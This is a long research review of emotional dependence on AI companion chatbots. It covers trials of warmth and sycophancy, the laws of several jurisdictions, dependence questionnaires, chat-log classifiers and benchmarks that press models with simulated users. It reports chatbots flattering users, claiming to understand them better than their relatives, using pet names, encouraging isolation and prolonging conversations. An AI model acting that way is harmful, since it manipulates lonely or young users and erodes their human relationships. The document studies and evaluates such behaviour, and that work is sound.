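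The researchers measured liking by asking people, after each conversation, how likeable and engaging the chatbot was. In the first conversation, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and come to enjoy the cold ones more. The researchers measured wanting by how sad people felt at the end of each week that the week's conversations were over. This sadness was 6 points higher with the warm versions, and it rose over the month. People also felt less understood as the weeks went by, which doesn't usually happen as a friendship deepens.

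A warm design can apparently make people want a chatbot more even as their enjoyment of it fades. But sadness is a questionable measure of wanting, since people can be sad that a holiday is over without craving another. The question closest to craving was whether people wished they could talk to the AI between sessions. It was part of a measure of reliance, which the warm design raised by less than 3 points.

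The topic of conversation mattered more. Discussing personal matters rather than politics raised reliance by almost 9 points. The pattern of growing sadness and falling enjoyment was about 9 percentage points more common among people who discussed personal topics with a warm chatbot than among those who discussed politics with a cold one. New York's law forbids chatbots to bring up a child's feelings unprompted, but a law can't sensibly stop children from raising the subject themselves.

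Attachment was highest at the moderately warm setting and lower at the warmest, which people also liked less. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was slightly cooler than the setting where attachment peaked. A rule that only tones down the most effusive companions could therefore bring them closer to the level of warmth at which people become most attached.

The trial varied all the warm behaviours together, so its results can't show which one caused the effect. Oregon restricts claims of emotional dependence on the user but not humour, which could account for most of the effect. The model also became more sycophantic as it became warmer, with its score on standard sycophancy tests rising from 37% at the coldest setting tested to 89% at the warmest.

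### Agreement and flattery

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, separated agreement from warmth by giving all their chatbots the same instructions about tone. One chatbot affirmed what the user thought, another stayed neutral and offered several perspectives, and a third challenged the user. In their longest study, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters with one of these chatbots every other day for three weeks or used no chatbot.

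People normally prefer to take personal problems to friends and family. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the agreeable one weakened that preference by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, mainly because people felt understood. People who used the agreeable chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 out of 7, versus 5.70), but they did not spend less time with other people. In a separate experiment, a single conversation with an agreeable chatbot led people to expect that a friend or relative would take more effort to understand them, which may help explain the lower satisfaction.

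These effects are small, and none amounts to dependence. They are still worrying, because three weeks is a short time and people seem to prefer agreeable chatbots. Of 500 people who tried all three chatbots without knowing which was which, 55% most wanted to continue with the agreeable one. Letting users choose a chatbot's personality is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a 2025 paper, also found that people had more trust in a sycophantic model's competence and integrity. The word "dependence" in the title is rather strong, because this part of the research concerned trust and whether people intended to use the model again.

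Ibrahim and colleagues varied agreement, not praise. Their experiment therefore supports a ban on excessive validation better than a ban on excessive praise, but California's legislators replaced the validation ban in SB 1119 with a praise ban.

Chatbots may change where people look for comfort even without special design features. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that people underestimate AI support until they try it, and that each good experience makes them more likely to choose AI over a person next time. It reports substantial shifts in preference among people who had not used a companion app and whose chatbot had no instructions to be supportive. If this is right, removing manipulative features such as begging and flattery would slow the process but not stop it, because the chatbot would still be available at any hour.

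The evidence on voice is less clear, because the apparent advantage of voice over typing in the ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues may come from how the researchers compared the groups. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) emphasises another finding from the trial, that people who trusted the chatbot more at the start, or felt more socially attracted to it, ended up more dependent. Their dependence may have as much to do with their own traits as with the chatbot's design. None of these experiments separately tested reward points, streaks or push notifications, which some laws restrict.

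### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

Researchers have criticised the most common safeguard, reminding users that they are talking to a chatbot, more directly than any other. Linnea Laestadius, who studies public health, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media, argue in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that these reminders may fail or do harm. Their first point, according to the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, is that people in relationships with chatbots already know what they are talking to and become attached anyway.

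The argument that reminders can backfire has two steps. First, people confide in chatbots partly because chatbots are not human and won't judge a teenager or repeat her secrets at school. Second, confiding in someone or something makes people feel closer to it. Reminding users that a chatbot is artificial could therefore encourage the disclosures that deepen the bond.

*Reminding people they're talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say* also suggests that someone who has turned to a chatbot out of loneliness may feel worse when reminded that nobody is there, while the same reminder would probably matter less during a casual chat. Campos-Castillo mentions a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed a wish to join the chatbot in its reality. The case shows that knowing a companion is artificial doesn't guarantee safety, though it can't show that a reminder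 caused any harm.

This argument rests on research on attachment, not on a trial of reminders. The two researchers want others to establish how reminders affect emotional dependence (Michigan State University, 2026). There is also some evidence in their favour. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month with a warm chatbot made AI seem 11 points out of 100 more conscious than a month with a cold one did, and slightly increased people's belief that it really is conscious. A single conversation did not change that belief. Reminders might counter this effect, but correcting people's beliefs would not necessarily make them less attached.

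The timing of a notice probably matters more than its wording. A notice at the start of a conversation seems unlikely to hurt anyone. But China's rules require one when a user shows signs of excessive dependence, and that user will often be lonely and in the middle of an emotional conversation. If Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are right, that is close to the worst moment to show one.

### Break reminders and time limits

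China's law requires a break reminder after two hours of continuous use and California's after three, so the reminders reach only people who use a companion for very long stretches. In the month-long trials, signs of attachment appeared among people who talked for only minutes a day, far below either threshold. Someone who opens an app twenty times a day for ten minutes might not see a reminder either, because the use isn't continuous.

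These trials did not test break reminders, so a reminder may still help someone who has lost track of time. But the experiments on goodbyes suggest that a better time to intervene is when the user says goodbye. Most of the people who stayed after saying goodbye already wanted to leave, and an obvious button that ended the conversation without a reply would have let them go without an argument.

Time limits are stricter, and China has tried them on video games. In 2019 it limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online play on ordinary days and three hours on holidays. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) compared play before and after the limits took effect, using records from Unity, a company whose software runs many games. GamesIndustry.biz reported in *Researchers find China's game time limits ineffective in reducing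 excessive play* that the data covered more than 7 billion hours of play on about 2.4 billion profiles between August 2019 and January 2020.

Heavy play did not fall. In a given week, an account was 1.14 times as likely to show heavy play after the limits as before. The researchers did not treat this as a real increase, because they had decided in advance that only a doubling would matter in practice. They reached the same conclusion after checking the stricter rules of 2021.

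The study is weaker evidence against time limits than its title suggests. China has about 1.4 billion people, so the 2.4 billion profiles must include many duplicates, and presumably many adults, to whom the limits did not apply. If children were only a small share of heavy players, even full compliance would barely have changed the figure. PocketGamer.biz reports that the study defined heavy play as more than four hours a day on at least six days a week. A child who cut back from three hours a day to ninety minutes to comply with the law would not have affected the results, because three hours was already below that threshold. A child who played on a parent's account would have looked like an adult.

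In 2021 China cut the allowance to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., on Fridays, weekends and holidays, according to TechSpot. Unlike the earlier study, *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents* (Zhou, Liao and colleagues, 2025) found that most adolescents, both ordinary and heavy players, complied and played less. Both results can be right, because Zhou and colleagues studied the people the rule was for and measured time spent playing instead of the share of accounts with extreme use.

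The gaming precedent therefore suggests that a strict limit can reduce children's hours of use, but it probably isn't evidence that a mild limit will. It offers much less guidance on dependence, because a child who keeps to a two-hour limit can still think about the companion for the rest of the day.

### Bans for minors

If age checks work, a ban should prevent some attachments from forming. Its effect on children who are already attached is harder to predict. *How AI Companionship Develops* found that people's feelings about their own companion strongly predicted how they saw an unfamiliar, generic chatbot not designed for companionship. The link from seeing a chatbot as an agent to becoming attached to it was weaker for the new chatbot but still present. A teenager who loses a Character.AI character might therefore turn to ChatGPT for some of the same needs.

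China's ban on virtual partners for minors leaves friendly assistants available, and the moderately warm chatbot in the trial by Kirk and colleagues resembled a friendly assistant more than a lover. Banning every chatbot that can comfort a child would close that gap, but it would also take away chatbots that help children with homework.

### Memory, and the cost of forgetting

In an experiment by Kirk and colleagues, giving a chatbot persistent memory had few effects on users. This weakens the intuitive case for limiting memory, which is that a companion seems to care if it asks about yesterday's argument. Half the participants used a chatbot that received summaries of their earlier conversations. They rated its memory at 84 out of 100, against 33 for the chatbot without summaries. But memory made no difference to how engaging or likeable people found the chatbot, or to their emotional and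 social health. Most other effects were also nil, though memory made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend and AI in general seem slightly more conscious.

One reason may be that a warm chatbot seems to remember people even when it doesn't. People whose chatbot remembered nothing still thought it more personalised if it was warm. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt increasingly understood by an agreeable chatbot that forgot every conversation. A limit on memory may therefore do little to reduce attachment if the chatbot remains warm and agreeable. However, the trial covered only a month of summaries, and its participants were adults who hadn't chosen their chatbot. It doesn't rule out a larger effect on a teenager who has spent a year building up a character.

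The harms of forgetting are easier to see. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, relays an example from the Future of Privacy Forum. A child tells a chatbot about her peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts. New York's act appears to bar the chatbot from using the allergy to warn her, because it is physical health information she gave in an earlier session.

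There are partial ways round this problem. The chatbot can say that the bar contains peanuts and is dangerous for anyone with a peanut allergy, without remembering anything about this child. It can also ask whether she has any allergies, because the act restricts unsolicited questions about emotions but not about food. The clause in the New York State Senate text covers only information "acquired from the user", so a parent could perhaps enter the allergy in the settings. But these options all depend on somebody having thought of allergies in advance, and memory is most useful for facts that nobody planned for.

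Roeingh raises the more serious case of a child who told a chatbot one evening that she was having suicidal thoughts. Suppose that the next morning she writes only that she can't face school. A chatbot that can't access the evening's conversation has no reason to treat this as more than a bad morning. Asking everyone who dislikes school about suicide would be a poor substitute for remembering the earlier conversation, and unlike in the chocolate bar example, nothing in her message should prompt a general warning.

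New York's memory clause has no exception for carrying a warning sign from one conversation into the next. It restricts only features that operate during an interaction with the user, so a company may still be free to have a trained person read the conversation afterward and contact someone. The act also leaves in force the state's 2025 companion law, which requires a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. A company could argue that carrying the warning forward is part of that protocol, but this would go against the plain words of the newer act, and a cautious lawyer might advise against doing it.

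The EU proposal and California's law avoid this by making exceptions for safety. The system must still detect which messages matter, and children often only hint. If a companion saves what a child says about her despair but not about her dog or her exams, she may also learn that she has to express despair to be remembered. No evidence shows that this happens, but companies that rely on the exception should check for it.

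A companion also doesn't have to mention everything it remembers. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) draws on users' accounts of welcome continuity and unwanted reminders, and treats whether, when and how to use a memory as separate design choices. In the suicide example, the system could keep a warning that makes it respond more carefully for the next few days, ask a direct question if the child seems to be struggling, and offer help sooner. It would not have to start the next conversation by repeating the worst thing she said the night before. If it also forgot the dog, it would keep most of the safety benefit while giving up the small talk that makes a companion seem like an old friend. New York could allow this design by adding a safety exception to its clause.

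## Can dependence be measured in a person?

Questionnaires can compare how strongly people feel they need a chatbot, but they can't yet identify who is emotionally dependent, because no scale for chatbots appears to have a cut-off score that researchers have checked against clinicians' judgement or against what later happened to people. Companies can also search conversations for signs of dependence, but there seem to be no published figures for how often such a search is right about an individual. If dependence is rare, even a very accurate search will be wrong about most of the people it flags.

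### Reliability, validity and cut-offs

A typical questionnaire lists statements such as "I feel anxious when I can't use it" and asks people how strongly they agree. The score is the average or total of the answers. A questionnaire is reliable if its results are consistent, so that a person who scores high today also scores high next week, and people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the others. Researchers usually report the second kind of consistency as Cronbach's alpha, which has a maximum of 1. They generally want it to be above about 0.7.

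Validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. Ten differently worded questions about whether someone likes dogs would produce a very consistent score, but that score wouldn't measure dependence on dogs.

A cut-off is the score above which a person counts as dependent. To choose one that isn't arbitrary, researchers need another way of knowing who is dependent, such as interviews by clinicians who haven't seen the scores, or a follow-up a year later to find out whose life got worse. They can then work out how many dependent people each possible cut-off would identify and how many others it would wrongly include.

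A scale can do well on reliability and badly on validity. Tiring and İslamoğlu (2026), in *Adaptation Study of the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale into Turkish*, gave a translated questionnaire to 301 adults in Turkey. Its alpha was an excellent 0.91. But when they tested whether all 11 statements measure a single thing, the answers fitted that idea poorly. (The usual index of misfit was 0.178, and researchers generally want it below about 0.08.)

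Tiring and İslamoğlu nevertheless judged the scale valid, partly because its scores correlated moderately (0.52) with scores on another questionnaire about AI dependence. This is weak support, since scores can correlate because both questionnaires have the same flaw. About a third of the participants also reported zero hours of ChatGPT use, so many of them can't have had much dependence to measure. Tiring and İslamoğlu suggest that future studies test the scale on clinical and adolescent groups.

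### The scales in the ChatGPT trial

In their four-week trial, Fang and colleagues measured dependence with part of the Affective Dependence Scale, which psychologists designed for dependence on other people. Sirvent-Ruiz et al. (2022) tested the original nine questions on 762 people. They included 212 who were emotionally dependent on someone, 272 who had an addiction but were not emotionally dependent, and 278 from the general population. Because clinicians already regarded some of the sample as dependent, the original scale is better supported than the chatbot questionnaires.

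The scale has two halves, one on submission (giving way and adapting to the other person) and one on craving (an urgent need for the other person that comes with disturbing feelings). Fang and colleagues used only the craving half and reworded it to refer to a chatbot. Leaving out submission makes sense, because few people have to give way to ChatGPT. But the clinical evidence for the original craving items may not apply to the reworded ones. Someone who agrees that she always needs her partner to be available may be in trouble, but someone who agrees that she always needs a chatbot to be available may just rely on it as she does on a search engine.

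A cut-off does exist for dependence on people. *Emotional Dependence and Narcissism in Couple Relationships* reports that people are classed as emotionally dependent if they score above 2.45 out of 5 on the longer inventory with which Sirvent-Ruiz et al. compared their scale. That figure can't be assumed to apply to the ChatGPT trial, where the average after a week was 1.45, because it belongs to a different set of 24 statements and nobody has shown that it separates healthy from unhealthy use of a chatbot.

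Fang and colleagues measured problematic use with the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, the questionnaire that Tiring and İslamoğlu later translated. It asks about preoccupation, loss of control, withdrawal-like feelings and interference with daily life, so it covers harm, which the craving questions mostly don't. It doesn't ask about affection, so someone with a purely cognitive reliance could score high. (Both papers describe the answers as running from 1 to 4 in one place and from 1 to 5 in another, which would matter a great deal if anyone set a cut-off.)

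After the first week, the average score for problematic use was 1.20, close to the minimum of 1. When nearly everyone is at the bottom of a scale, the average can rise because a few people became seriously dependent or because many moved from "strongly disagree" to "disagree". Only the first would worry a regulator, and the average alone doesn't show which happened. The trial does provide some evidence that the dependence measure is reliable, since people who scored high on it after a week tended to score high at the end.

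One team has reworded the craving questions again, for use with teenagers. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* reports that five experts rated the new wording for relevance and clarity, and at least four of them approved each statement. Their approval is a good reason to think that teenagers will understand the statements, but it doesn't establish that a teenager who agrees with them is dependent.

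### Questionnaires about bonds with AI

Several newer scales measure the relationship itself. Researchers at Waseda University developed the Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale, which uses two dimensions from research on human attachment. People high in attachment anxiety want emotional reassurance from AI and fear that its replies will be inadequate, while those high in avoidance prefer to keep an emotional distance from it. According to Cosmos' *Is your chatbot your friend?*, the main study had 265 participants and followed two pilot studies.

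This scale describes how someone relates to AI but doesn't classify them as dependent or not. The widower who talks to an AI companion every night might score low on both dimensions, because he is comfortable with it and doesn't worry about how it will answer. Someone who rarely uses AI but worries about its replies could score high for anxiety.

The Machine Companionship scale measures a person's relationship with one particular companion. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) describes seven questions about whether the interactions are purposeful and good for both sides, and five about bonding and being in step with each other. Both sets of questions are highly reliable. *Measuring Machine Companionship* (2025), which introduced the scale, tested whether scores correlate with related attitudes and predict relevant outcomes. A high score means a rich companionship, which could be very good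 for the person.

Other scales do have "dependence" or "dependency" in their names or headings, but their questions often describe attachment. The LLM-D12 separates practical dependency from relationship dependency. People score higher on relationship dependency if they agree that they share details of their private life with the AI, that they treat it as a genuine companion or that it makes them feel less alone. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) lists another relationship dependency item, that the AI makes the person's social life more interesting, which most people would call a benefit. A shy man who practises conversations with a chatbot and then enjoys a party would get a higher dependency score.

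The scale in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) is more directly about emotional dependence. Its statements include ones about being afraid of losing the emotional connection, finding the AI indispensable to one's emotional life, and being deeply dependent on talking to it. It also covers guilt about neglecting the AI and wanting to comfort it, which the older technology questionnaires would miss. But these statements are all about feelings, so someone could agree with every one while sleeping well and seeing friends.

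Scales for students come closer to covering harm and loss of control. *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a scale with 20 items on uncontrollable use, withdrawal, mood changes and negative impacts. *Development and validation of the AI dependence scale for Chinese undergraduates* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) presents a 22-item scale, AIDep-22. One AIDep-22 item, according to *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates*, is about having tried to use AI less without ever succeeding for long.

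The man who keeps deleting and reinstalling his companion app would agree with that statement. But AIDep-22 also asks whether people hand their academic tasks to AI and let it think for them, and these questions largely determine the total. He might therefore get a low total despite having an emotional problem.

| Questionnaire | What it asks about | Tested on | Does it cover harm or failure to cut down? |
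|---|---|---|---|
| Affective Dependence Scale | Craving for another person and submission to them | 762 people, 212 of them emotionally dependent on someone | Mainly distress |
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, Turkish version | Preoccupation, loss of control, interference with daily life | 301 adults | Yes |
| Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale | Wanting reassurance from AI, or distance from it | 265 people | No |
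| Machine Companionship scale | Mutual benefit and closeness with one companion | People who use AI companions | No |
| Conversational AI Dependence Scale | Uncontrollable use, withdrawal, mood, negative impacts | Chinese college students | Yes |
| AIDep-22 | Emotional, practical and cognitive dependence, loss of control | Chinese undergraduates | Failure to cut down |

A useful scale for companion users would have to combine emotional need, failed attempts to cut down, and harm. None of the scales in the table does this for a particular companion. *How AI Companionship Develops* at least measured attachment separately from three signs of addiction: how far the companion dominates a person's thoughts, whether they need more of it over time, and how they feel without it. A person can then score high for attachment and low for the signs of addiction, as the widower probably would.

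*Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* measured dependence with eight questions about excessive trust in chatbots, compulsive consultation and difficulty functioning without them. The scale has no clinical cut-off, so the researchers treated dependence as a matter of degree. That is fine for studying whether anxious students score higher, but a law that requires an alert for dependent users needs a way to decide who is dependent.

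There is also little evidence on whether high scores predict later harm. *A One-Year Longitudinal Study Examining the Direct and Indirect Effects* measured workers' dependence on AI and then examined how it related to their engagement at work. Following people over time is the right approach, but disengagement from a job is very different from the harm that worries lawmakers. A better study would follow companion users for a year and record their sleep, schoolwork and friendships.

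### People who call themselves dependent

When researchers ask people directly whether they are dependent, the answers don't match scores on dependence questionnaires well. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. About a quarter (74 people) agreed at least somewhat that they were dependent on AI chatbots, but this group's overall score on each dependence questionnaire was on the "disagree" side.

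On single questions, at least half of the people who described themselves as dependent disagreed that they relied on chatbots too much. When asked whether they were emotionally dependent, they typically chose the strongest possible disagreement, as did everyone else.

Milton and colleagues conclude that the questionnaires miss part of how young people experience dependence. That may be right, but the questionnaires and the young people's accounts also seem to concern different kinds of dependence. Only five of the 74 participants used chatbots for companionship. Others described depending on AI to pass a maths class, write code or decide where to eat. One felt a need to talk to a chatbot before making any decision. These people were reporting cognitive reliance, which questions about craving were unlikely to detect.

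In the survey, people who called themselves dependent used chatbots several times a day, while the others typically used them several times a week. The dependent group's use had also grown more. Session length did not clearly distinguish the groups, so a legally required break reminder after two or three hours would be a poor way to find dependent users in this sample. People who spend evenings in roleplay on a companion app may well be different.

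### Is it an addiction?

The nearest recognised diagnosis is gaming disorder in the World Health Organization's ICD-11. It requires impaired control over gaming, growing priority given to gaming, continued gaming despite harm, and significant impairment in an important part of life, such as family, education or work. A clinician can ask the patient, and perhaps the parents, about each of these.

Questionnaires for specific internet-use disorders already exist. Saffari, Chen and colleagues, in *A comprehensive measure assessing different types of problematic use of the internet*, studied one, the ACSID-11, among Chinese adolescents. It would be fairly easy to add AI companions to the activities such a test covers, but harder to decide what counts as impairment in someone who had few friends before installing the app.

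In *People are not becoming “AIholic”* (2025), Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux reject the idea of "ChatGPT addiction". Bursa's newspaper summary, *Study* (2025), reports their view that no solid evidence supports a clinical addiction to such tools. They criticise how researchers diagnose it and point to the lack of evidence that it impairs people's lives.

Their criticism of the methods is largely justified. *Artificial intelligence dependency in college students*, a critical review, notes that early scales often adapted existing questionnaires for technology addiction. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, for example, modified questions about smartphones, and the study of work engagement did the same. If a questionnaire is based on the assumption that AI use resembles an addiction, agreement with its items can't show that the assumption is right. Many people feel anxious when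 they can't reach their sister and have tried and failed to call her less often, but nobody would diagnose them with an addiction.

UBC Science's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) treats addiction as real and presents Shen and colleagues' study of Reddit posts, which connects addiction with chatbots' ability to grant almost any request with little effort. The study started from people who said they had a problem, which avoids one weakness of the questionnaires. But it is hard to tell from such posts how badly the habit has affected someone's life.

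A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) compares free chatbots to a drug dealer's free samples. It adds that many people can use drugs without becoming addicted, while for others drugs destroy lives. The dealer comparison is about business incentives and is not evidence about users. The point about addiction is stronger, because trials in which the average adult comes to little harm can't rule out addiction in a small minority.

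Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues have the stronger argument when they object to treating a high questionnaire score as an addiction. Their argument is weaker when applied to the man who has deleted his app six times. If he is losing sleep and his job is in danger, he fits much of the description of gaming disorder, except that he isn't playing a game, and a doctor would want to help him whatever the manuals call his problem. No single established disorder is likely to cover him, the student who needs ChatGPT for every essay, and the girl who is in love with a character.

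### Detecting dependence from chat logs

A company doesn't need to survey users if it can detect signs of dependence in their conversations. Phang and colleagues describe how OpenAI did this in its study of heavy ChatGPT users. A language model was given part of a conversation and a question, such as whether the user was seeking support, and answered yes, no or unsure. Five broad classifiers first checked for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and possible dependence. If one gave a positive result, the system ran the related classifiers from a set of 20 more specific ones, which checked for signs such as affectionate language or the chatbot's use of pet names.

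Phang and colleagues checked each classifier only against a small set of internal examples. They present the results as statistics about patterns of use rather than as precise descriptions of individual interactions, and they don't report what share of dependent users the system would identify. The best outside check is a comparison with about 400 users who also answered a survey. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend showed emotional signs in more of their conversations. This supports the classifiers as measures of emotional use, but neither emotional use nor considering ChatGPT a friend is the same as dependence.

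Several features of the method would cause trouble if a company used it to judge individuals:

- One positive message can be enough to mark a whole conversation, so long conversations produce more false alarms. The heaviest users tend to have the longest ones.
- Some classifiers judge the chatbot's messages. A companion that calls everyone "sweetheart" would make all its users look more emotionally involved.
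- In ordinary use, most classifiers found signs 3 to 10 times as often in spoken conversations as in typed ones. In the four-week trial, it was typed conversations that showed more. A threshold that suits one setting may therefore fail in another.

Classifiers that search for affection may also miss many people who score high on dependence questionnaires. Fang and colleagues compared behaviour with questionnaire scores and found that high dependence was more associated with heavy use of ChatGPT for advice, explanations and brainstorming than with emotional conversations.

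Hours of use are easier to record and reveal less about what a person said, but they are a weak guide to dependence. In the trial, people whose daily use was one standard deviation above average scored only about 0.10 points higher for dependence on a five-point scale. The tenth of participants who used ChatGPT most did show a clearer rise in dependence and problematic use, so it is reasonable to look more closely at very heavy users, but not to conclude from hours alone that they are dependent. The widower and the fifteen-year-old who has dropped her friends may both talk to a companion for two hours every night, and they differ in what happens outside the app.

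The risk to privacy depends on what the company does with the results. Phang and colleagues had software classify the conversations without any person reading them, and they kept only the resulting categories. But to follow people over time, they linked those categories to internal user identifiers. A company that had to warn dependent users would also have to act on individual results. It would then hold a record that a particular person may be dependent, which could embarrass her in a data breach or a divorce case, and which advertisers might value. In the EU, such a label might count as health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly.

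Better detection would probably need even more information. To establish harm, a company would have to know whether a user still sees her friends, how well she sleeps and what marks she gets. The companion could ask her, but that would mean questioning a possibly vulnerable person about her private life to keep her from becoming too close to the companion.

### Why most alarms could be false

Suppose an app has a million users and 0.15% of them are dependent. That percentage is OpenAI's estimate of the share of ChatGPT's weekly users who show signs of heightened attachment. Suppose also that a detector catches 90% of dependent users and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. These accuracy figures are invented and probably generous. The second column of numbers shows the same detector's results if 5% of users were dependent.

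| | 0.15% dependent | 5% dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent users | 1,500 | 50,000 |
| Dependent users it flags | 1,350 | 45,000 |
| Dependent users it misses | 150 | 5,000 |
| Other users it wrongly flags | 9,985 | 9,500 |
| Total flagged | 11,335 | 54,500 |
| Share of flagged users who are dependent | 12% | 83% |

If 0.15% of users are dependent, about seven in eight of the detector's alarms are false, even though it wrongly flags only 1% of users who aren't dependent. That 1% far outnumbers all the dependent users. For most alarms to be correct, the detector would have to wrongly flag fewer than about one in 740 users who aren't dependent.

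Repeated checks increase the number of people wrongly flagged. If the detector ran every week with a 1% false-positive rate and its mistakes were independent, about 41% of users who were never dependent would get at least one false alarm within a year (1 − 0.99⁵²). In practice, the mistakes would often involve the same people, such as those who write emotionally, so fewer users would get false alarms but some would get them repeatedly.

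A second check can make the flags much more reliable. If a company retested everyone flagged in the 0.15% case with an equally accurate test whose errors were independent of the first test's, about 1,215 dependent users and 100 others would still be flagged. More than nine in ten flags would then be correct, but the company would miss 285 dependent users instead of 150. However, a second classifier that reads the same messages will tend to repeat the first one's mistakes. A check that uses new information, such as a short interview, would work better but be more intrusive.

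The harm done by false alarms depends on what follows them. Telling 9,985 people unnecessarily that they are talking to software is a nuisance, and perhaps upsetting for the lonely ones, but cutting them off from their companions would be much worse.

The jump from 12% to 83% comes entirely from the number of dependent users. That number may really be higher on a companion app than on ChatGPT, in which case the detector would be more useful there. But a regulator could also produce the higher figure by choosing a looser definition, such as counting everyone who talks to a companion daily and would miss it. Flagging the widower would then count as a success even though nothing in his life has gone wrong. If the law instead requires harm and failed attempts to cut down, a correct alarm identifies someone who probably needs help, but such people may be so rare that most alarms are false.

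## Can a product be tested for its tendency to create dependence?

Researchers can test a chatbot for behaviour that plausibly encourages dependence, such as telling a lonely user that it understands her better than her friends do. Testing the chatbot avoids the false alarms and intrusion of diagnosing users. But the main tests score what a chatbot writes in artificial conversations, and their developers have not shown that chatbots with worse scores have more dependent users. To find out, a company would have to give different versions of its chatbot to comparable groups of people and track their dependence for months.

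### How a test runs

Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, tested ten general-purpose models against 809 criteria, including a set of 15 on emotional dependence. They followed the same steps for each criterion:

1. The researchers define a behaviour that someone could recognise in a transcript, such as undermining the user's other relationships, and decide whether it counts for or against the chatbot.
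2. A language model writes three scenarios meant to bring the behaviour out. Each includes a character for the user, a reason for the conversation, and things the user must do at set points, such as rejecting the last answer. Every scenario has a teenage and an adult version.
3. A second model, Claude Sonnet 5, plays the user for up to six turns. It adapts to the replies and keeps pushing for a failure. The chatbot under test sees only the messages.
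4. A third model, GPT-5.6 Luna, reads the whole conversation and decides whether the behaviour occurred. It doesn't know whether the behaviour counts as good or bad.
5. The chatbot passes if it showed a desirable behaviour or avoided an undesirable one.

One conversation shows why a test should continue past the first reply. A simulated user complained that their sister had responded to a story about stress at work with unwanted advice. Gemini 3.7 Flash replied sympathetically, and when the user asked whether it understood them better than their sister did, it distinguished its replies from human understanding. But when the user pressed the comparison, Gemini called itself a "much cleaner, more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation".

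### Tests of companionship

For an earlier benchmark, *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) sent 368 messages to four models and graded only the first reply to each. They based the messages on 53 Reddit posts in which people described ChatGPT as a companion, so the messages express things like grief, love, or a preference for AI over people. Another model, Qwen-3, rated every reply low, medium or high on several traits. Four reinforce companionship: excessive agreement, human-like expressions, attempts to prolong the conversation, and presenting AI as better than people. Another four maintain boundaries, such as suggesting that the user talk to a friend or a professional.

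All four models reinforced companionship more than they maintained boundaries. Gemma-3 did this the most and Phi-4 the least. The models rarely presented AI as better than people. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to resist when users treated it as a friend or partner, but it was among the least likely to set boundaries when users disclosed a vulnerability such as loneliness or grief.

INTIMA measures companionship rather than dependence. If a widower says he enjoys talking to the chatbot, a warm reply counts as reinforcing companionship, even if he sees his friends every weekend. Longer answers are also more likely to show any of the traits, good or bad, so length affects the results. Kaffee and colleagues describe how Qwen-3 graded the answers but mention no comparison with human graders.

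Newer tests are meant to fix some of this. *CompanionBench* (2026), an interactive test in Chinese and English, criticises earlier benchmarks for combining warmth and substance in a single score, which rewards the flattery a good companion should avoid. It also criticises them for using fixed scripts, which can't adapt to what the chatbot says, and for relying on a single model as judge, which may favour answers from models in its own family.

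*Beyond Small Talk* (2026) applied INTIMA's measures to conversations in which a simulated user gradually discloses more, and used three judges instead of one. All three gave different ratings in only about 1.57% of cases. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because the figure leaves out cases in which two judges agreed and the third did not, and judges choosing at random among the three possible ratings would all differ only 22% of the time.

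### What ImpactBench found about dependence

On the emotional dependence criteria, the ten models showed the desirable behaviours in 62.8% of conversations but avoided the undesirable ones in only 35.0%. Claude Sonnet 5 avoided them most often, in 43 of 72 conversations. Some individual scores look alarmingly low. The models avoided encouraging the user to continue or come back in 1.7% of the relevant conversations, avoided pet names in 13.3%, and avoided encouraging isolation in 23.3%.

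These are not rates for ordinary use, because the simulated users were trying to provoke a failure. Each percentage also rests on few conversations. Ten models, three scenarios and two age groups make 60 conversations per criterion, so 1.7% is a single pass. (It would be surprising if frontier models called most people "darling". Presumably the simulated users pressed for it.)

The teenage versions gave mixed results. With teenagers, models were 20 percentage points less likely than with adults to give emotional support without also claiming affection or exclusive availability, and 10 points more likely to claim thoughts or feelings about the user. With 30 conversations per age group, those are differences of six and three conversations. Across all the undesirable behaviours in the set, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues could not rule out a difference of zero between teenagers and adults.

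GPT-5.6 Luna, the grader, judged the same 240 conversations three times and gave the same verdict each time in 82.5% of them. It agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3% of the cases used for comparison. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.667. That is decent, but the experts agreed less with one another. Where several rated the same conversations, pairs of experts gave the same answer between 44.4% and 73.3% of the time, depending on the criterion. Those criteria came from a different set, so the figures don't show how well anyone can recognise dependence-building behaviour in particular.

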